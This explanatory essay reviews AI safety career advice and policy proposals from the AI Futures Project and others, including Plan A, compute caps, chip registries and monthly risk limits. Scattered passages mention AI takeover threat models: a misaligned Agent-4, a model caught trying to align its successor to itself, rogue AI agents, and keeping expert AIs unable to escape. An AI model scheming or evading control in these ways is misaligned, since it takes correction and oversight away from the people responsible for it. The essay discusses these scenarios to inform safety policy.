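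Michael Dickens looked at the question more systematically in a review of AI safety work commissioned by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The views are his own. He found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, although many people expect the opposite, and he saw some evidence that violent protests backfire. From this he infers that advocacy milder than protest probably doesn't backfire, though he says he has no direct evidence. He thinks some past advocacy did harm because it encouraged people to build AI by telling them how important it would be, so he recommends emphasising the danger.

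Dickens recommends advocacy mainly because so few people do it. There are three governance researchers for every advocate, according to an estimate from LinkedIn data. The review's summary puts funding for advocacy and other work to get safety ideas adopted at less than 10% of research funding, but Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to estimate this. Scarcity makes an extra advocate valuable only if politicians can be persuaded. Dickens cites SB 1047 on this point, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed but the governor vetoed.

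ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, offers a more organised alternative. *How to Help* asks American citizens to contact their senators through an automated form. It asks organisations to identify the officials who deal with AI, meet them, explain the risk and offer them a policy brief. Once an organisation has contacted more than five officials, ControlAI will advise it directly. The form takes little effort, but it may count for less than the volunteer's persistent personal contact. It also commits the sender to ControlAI's policies, so anyone who prefers the AI Futures Project's proposals would do better to write a separate letter.

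Since lobbying and peaceful protest appear more neglected than research, they deserved more than one sentence.

### Donations and the project's own appeal

Lifland says many AI safety organisations are short of money and directs readers to Manifund, a donation site. He links to the AI Futures Project's own page there and lists the project among places to work. He is open about the connection, but gives no reason to think that money or talent would do more good at the project than elsewhere.

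The AI Futures Project was seeking $1.9–4.7 million to continue through 2026 and make up to five job offers. By September 2025, it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The total of $4.49 million was near the top of its range, and the project said most of its funding gap had closed. The fund would match the next $500,000 in donations.

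The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a larger figure, $2,035,000, which includes the $500,000 for matching and $95,000 that the fund had already paid out. Subtracting both leaves exactly $1.44 million. The project's grant was the largest on the fund's published list and exceeded the combined $1,409,000 for METR, IAPS and MATS.

Within three months of the guide's publication, the project needed small donations much less than readers might have thought. But its budget ran only to the end of 2026, so it may need money again. It still accepts donations, and it has a reason to want more small ones because it relies mainly on the fund and one large donor.

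The wider funding shortage may also be easing. In 2026 EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker, launched a fund for work on transformative AI because it expected a lot of philanthropic money to arrive and too few organisations to spend it. If that's right, starting or running an organisation will become more valuable relative to donating. EA Funds is still asking for donations to the new fund, which started with only about $1 million.

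### An undergraduate and a software engineer

A second-year economics student following Lifland's advice in December 2026 would read, take a course with a friend and join the AI safety club. She could apply to MATS from 17 December, and its summer dates might let her take part without leaving university. MATS has tracks in forecasting and policy as well as technical research. Horizon also accepts students, but places its junior fellows only in think tanks. Halstead is an encouraging example, since he works for the project while finishing a mathematics degree at MIT.

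The guide doesn't help her choose between the six kinds of work or tell her how to find out whether she is good at any of them. A course and a summer programme would give her some evidence before she graduates. If every programme rejected her, her only remaining options would be to take part in the club, write on her own and apply again.

A software engineer with twelve years' experience has more options and more to lose. He could do technical research, secure model weights or manage people at a safety organisation. MATS accepts technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning, and Pivotal's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions a past fellow with 20 years in software. Horizon runs a Career Accelerator for people moving into policy. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026),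 it helps mid-career people who need money and contacts for a transition of three to twelve months.

If he earns $200,000 a year, twelve weeks at MATS would pay him about $27,000 less than his job, but would include free housing. If he instead kept the job and donated a tenth of his salary, the $20,000 would cover less than half of the $43,200 in stipend and compute that MATS provides to each fellow, not counting housing and staff costs.

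On those figures, his full-time work looks worth far more than his donation, but if another good candidate would have filled the job, he adds only the difference between the two of them. A donation might help start someone else's whole career. The choice depends on how much better he would be than the next applicant, which Lifland doesn't discuss. The engineer can find out by applying before he resigns. Lifland encourages readers to apply even though the programmes are selective.

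### How the advice changed in 2026

Todd's advice of May 2026 deals more fully with uncertain timelines. He described three scenarios to Qureshi, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau, and argued that people needn't all plan for the earliest. A senior official who has influence now and may have little later should act as if time is short, while a new graduate has little influence to lose and can spend longer building skills. Todd also thinks people without a background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy jobs within a couple of months, which is much faster than most of the fellowships.

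Todd advises students choosing skills to start from what is valuable today. He thinks someone who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber just because AI will automate office work first. He would steer that student toward office work that is harder to automate, such as managing people or handling messy problems. For the software engineer, this is a reason to consider management as well as programming.

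Kokotajlo's advice has become much more specific. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours asked him who should prepare for a slowdown. He said that people who understand hardware, and sometimes software, should build prototypes of verification devices, such as an "inference-only" kit that would let a data centre keep serving customers but not do large training runs. He wants companies to set up divisions to make such equipment. He asked policy people to pursue modest domestic measures, such as stronger whistleblower protections and more AI experts in government.

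Kokotajlo doesn't think an agreement has to wait for this hardware. The United States and China could send inspectors to check by hand that the chips are switched off, but then the data centres would serve nobody. The engineers' work would make a slowdown much cheaper, and therefore easier for governments to accept. He estimates that the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would then add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. This gives the software engineer a clearer task, but Kokotajlo names no company that is hiring for it.

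The day after *Plan A* came out, its lead author, Thomas Larsen, published the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work, a list of open questions for researchers. He asked for equally detailed scenarios for rival plans, such as an indefinite halt or an international research project. He also asked how China's Communist Party would view the deal, and where the line falls between helping someone learn and persuading them. He wanted a better economic model because "we aren't economists", which gives the economics student a possible project. Larsen invited serious researchers to contact the team and said it was considering substantial prizes.

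Some of the questions matter whatever governments do. Larsen's team estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A six-month explosion would then take about three years, with a range of 21 months to four years. Anyone designing a limit on compute needs a better estimate. Larsen notes that many of his other questions, such as how to cap the number of robots, matter only if governments slow AI a great deal. The project gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, so a researcher with only a few years to contribute would do better to start with compute.

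## The government proposals that followed

In his guide, Lifland told officials and AI companies to wait for detailed recommendations. Before those came out, the AI Futures Project published a method for testing them, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, in October 2025. The team challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is following their own incentives.

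One of the team's examples is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. In AI 2027, OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned while a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and give up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma.

The test also changed the team's own plans. In a draft of their next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. The team noticed that neither country could verify that the other had paused, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and moved verification up their list of real-world priorities.

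A proposal that passes isn't necessarily good. The team compares the scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. Every bidder should provide one, but it doesn't win the contract by itself. A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a story in which they follow their incentives will mislead. That objection is serious for a plan that depends on a bargain between two governments.

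### Marsh's early priorities

The first concrete recommendations came in December 2025, when Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, published *Early US policy priorities for AGI* as a guest post on the project's blog. Marsh wasn't writing on the project's behalf, but he says most of its staff tentatively agreed with him. He introduced four labels that the team had been using internally.

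| Plan | Who leads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, by agreement | Slow AI development and check that the other side does too |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | Build a lead of at least a year, sabotage uncooperative rivals, then spend the lead on alignment research |
| C | One or more companies with some concern about alignment | Gather compute and get ahead, to buy time for alignment later |
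| D | Private companies, the foremost of them unconcerned about alignment | Race to superintelligence while a few employees work on the risks |

Marsh considered Plan A by far the safest and also the least likely. He appears to think it would carry at most half of Plan B's risk of a takeover, by AI or by people. A government that races has no good way to stop. It can try to impose its will on China, hand control to AIs it may not be able to trust, or seek a deal later, when there are more chips to find and the two countries trust each other less.

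Marsh's first priority was to help the government understand what was coming. He proposed a joint select committee of Congress, a small group from both houses that would investigate AI companies for two years. It would have its own expert staff and the power to subpoena executives, even for confidential information. The existing committees are large and overburdened, and few of their members know the subject. He acknowledged that a more expert government might also be better at seizing control of AI, but he thought secret action by company leaders was the larger danger.

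The second priority was to prepare for a deal. Each country would worry that the other had hidden chips, or was using its declared chips to train forbidden models. To address the first worry, Marsh proposed a registry of the location and owner of every AI chip above some level of performance. American intelligence agencies could start on it at once, because large data centres are hot and hard to hide. Inside the United States, the Defense Production Act may already let officials demand the information. The two countries could later compare registries.

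For the second, he wanted the kind of inference-only equipment that Kokotajlo later urged engineers to build, which would run only models on an approved list. He expected AI companies to lobby hard against any deal that meant unplugging their chips. Marsh suggested publicly funding working prototypes, testing them in small American data centres, and training a few thousand installers and auditors.

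He left out export controls on chips because he wasn't sure they helped. A larger American lead might make China more willing to negotiate, but it might also make the United States less willing.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its full recommendation, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Written by Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others, it is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and hold superintelligence back until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The authors recommend the deal but don't expect it to happen. They do intend the consequences they describe as predictions of what would follow from it.

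In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo summarized the plan in four principles. Governments should buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. Companies should publish nearly everything about how they train AI but keep customers' conversations private. Access to AI should spread widely, so that no company or president has the only army of expert AIs. He expects the first two principles to widen access, because slow, public research lets others catch up.

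The last principle, reversibility, addresses a danger that the deal creates. Chips keep accumulating while AI development is slow. If the deal collapsed after several years, the countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute, and the intelligence explosion would be even faster. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, the countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since it began. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

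*Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's own account of the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still have an agreement. Only a few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors at the factories can make sure that new chips go to licensed buyers. Investigators find existing chips by looking for large data centres and tracing the rest through sales records. Both countries then move the chips to sites that the other side's auditors can inspect, and install monitoring equipment there. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to develop.

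The team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Smuggling makes the 98.5% target look ambitious. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, or about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. To leave only 1.5% of that total hidden, investigators would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips, even if they found every legal one. Sales records are least helpful for finding smuggled chips. But many of these chips probably sit in large data centres, where power use would reveal them, and by 2029 they should be a smaller share of the total.

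In the scenario, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities during the early 2030s and stop at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment. Safety at this stage depends on the AIs being unable to escape, so nobody has to prove that their goals are good. The pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved.

Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to Russian roulette with everyone's lives. The authors give 5–20% odds that anything like the plan happens, which implies only a 4–17% chance that the world both adopts it and survives. Kokotajlo defends the plan as better than every alternative, and doubts that people will solve alignment in time.

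### Rules at home before a treaty

Within a month, the project had changed the order of its recommendations. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August after about a week's work, suggested that the United States might begin alone. In AI 2040, the treaty comes before any serious domestic regulation, but the team now thought domestic rules could come first and grow into a treaty.

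The guide listed six conditions for a prepared world, one of which was that the two countries would slow down if safety required it. By August 2026, the team was confident that aggressive pacing would be right once AI reached the Automated Coder milestone, and its members disagreed only about whether to start sooner.

The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could still stockpile data and make their models cheaper to run, but they couldn't train new frontier models.

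A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by AI, because work done for customers could otherwise feed back into research. Auditors with extensive access would check that companies followed these rules.

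Safety research and capabilities research overlap, and a company knows much more than its regulator about which kind it is doing. The team would avoid disputes over this by making companies publish the code and results from the share of compute reserved for safety. A company that used this share to improve its products would then be funding work that also helped its competitors. But researchers might keep their best code out of safety experiments to protect it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The team would therefore start at about 5%, allow some redactions, and move towards 25% once the rules worked. In its forecasts, the team assumes that even a 25% safety share would speed up capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly.

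The alternative to minimum shares is a rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The rule would have little effect if AI is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as a new one, but a large effect during an intelligence explosion, when the old model would be far weaker. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. The public would also get new models before companies used them internally, which would reverse the secrecy that Kokotajlo feared in 2025. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which the team thinks they could learn with practice.

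### A monthly limit on risk

All these rules limit the speed of AI development because speed is easier to measure than danger. The team would prefer to limit the danger directly, once someone has built a system for doing so. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month.

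The 1% comes from an example. Suppose that at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to get from the Automated Coder to a system that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. Suppose also that regulation could cut the risk to 40% without letting China get ahead. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month has the same independent risk *r*, the chance of avoiding takeover throughout is (1 − *r*)^54. A 40% total risk means this chance is 60%, so *r* is 0.94%, or roughly 1%. The same formula gives 2.5% a month for the full-speed case, so companies would have to cut their monthly risk by nearly two-thirds.

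The example keeps the period at 18 months, although regulation would probably lengthen it. If it lasted another year, a 1% risk in each of the 90 company-months would add up to about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.57% per company. A flat monthly limit would therefore become much less effective as development slowed, unless the government tightened it. The team expects the risk to be lower early in this period and higher later, so its limit wouldn't be flat.

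The team admits that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But companies might struggle to meet even 1%, because they would need to plan for events such as a training run producing a much more capable model than expected.

A risk limit rewards companies for using safer methods as well as slower ones. A company that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself would have a reason to withdraw the model, whereas under a compute rule it could keep using the model at a slower pace. But risk estimates are judgements. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse because cheating is easier to prove. Assessors also have little practice, since the METR report that the team cites as a precedent gives no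 numerical estimate of risk.

More safety research could also reduce the risk without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can take compute for safety from customers or from capabilities research. Starting from the same 75% risk, taking compute from customers and spending it early cuts the risk to 51% without changing when new capabilities arrive. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. This challenges the project, which would give customers more compute. But Gan's regulator can delay each capability only up to a deadline, so the model leaves out the long delays that Plan A was designed for. The result also depends on how much a given amount of research improves safety, which nobody knows.

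### The Senate and the audited cap

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo made two requests to a Senate subcommittee. He asked for much more transparency, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue AI agents, with six days on OpenAI's premises. He also asked the government to move compute away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their compute for it, and suggested 10% instead. The rest could go to useful products, safety research and lower prices. He told the senators that if the two companies were really pacing themselves, and not just talking about it, their progress towards automated research should visibly slow.

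Meeting either request requires measuring how companies use their compute. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips depends on such measurement. Even the nine-month rule would fail if a company could run its newest model on unmonitored chips. By then, Lifland was also calling for companies to start pacing as soon as possible.

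A week later, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027. They estimate that the cap would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they recommend that governments use the year to set up Plan A or a full international halt.

In the version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that a company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether the company had classified them correctly.

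Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, still far below half. The August proposal left only 5% for capabilities, so the possible error would be larger than the whole allowance. The looser cap is therefore easier to enforce.

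### Objections to slowing AI

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* thought the scenario took the politics for granted. In it, American leaders believe by 2028 that superintelligence is near and that AI policy must involve China. The reader thought most politicians saw AI policy and China as separate issues, and that a government frightened of AI companies might simply take them over.

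There is some public support for going slower. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. People who think so don't necessarily want a treaty with China, and the authors themselves give Plan A low odds, which concedes much of the point. Alexander's defence is that political change happens in crises, when governments reach for whatever plan is ready. A ready plan would be useful in a crisis, but a president who nationalised the companies would still gain the concentrated power that Plan A is supposed to prevent.

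If governments did have the will for Plan A, they might do better to halt development. A halt has fewer parts that can fail, and a switched-off data centre is easy to inspect. A halt could also start sooner, because it wouldn't need tools for monitoring working data centres. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that those tools aren't ready.

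Alexander replies that agreements rarely last. The New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026, three years after its suspension, and he says the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Meanwhile, work on a hidden project would continue, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. These are good reasons to use the time under an agreement well, but they also apply to Plan A, which needs an agreement to hold for about a decade. The main disagreement is over whether to build expert-level AIs during that time to help solve alignment. Larsen and Dean now accept either plan as a successor to their cap.

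The most common objection to acting alone is that China would take the lead, and josefely argues that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work. The project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if China got close. It could also use the time to improve security, since a lead helps little if China can steal the models.

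Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China used half its compute for AI research, American companies under a 15% cap would still have 2.7 times as much research compute as China, but under a 5% cap they would have slightly less. By this measure, the United States looks able to accept a 15% cap, although American compute is divided among rival companies and China might pool its own. But the cap gains about a year, and China needs about a year to catch up with a United States that has stopped completely. If no deal followed, the United States could end up using much of its lead for safety, as in Marsh's Plan B but without the sabotage.

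Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to attempt pacing soon but complains that nobody knows what it means in practice. Dean and Larsen's cap is a fairly precise answer, though they admit they can't clearly define capabilities research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, prefers low-regret measures (steps that make sense however AI develops) to pacing. Much of the project's groundwork is of this kind. A chip registry, audited disclosures and verification research would all give officials useful information without slowing anyone down.

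The two approaches differ on when to limit what companies do with their compute. The project argues against waiting because, by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, companies may already have passed more dangerous ones. An early cap will have delayed useful technology for little benefit if AI development turns out to be slow, but a cap that starts too late can't recover the lost time. The choice therefore depends heavily on how soon one expects AI to automate its own research.
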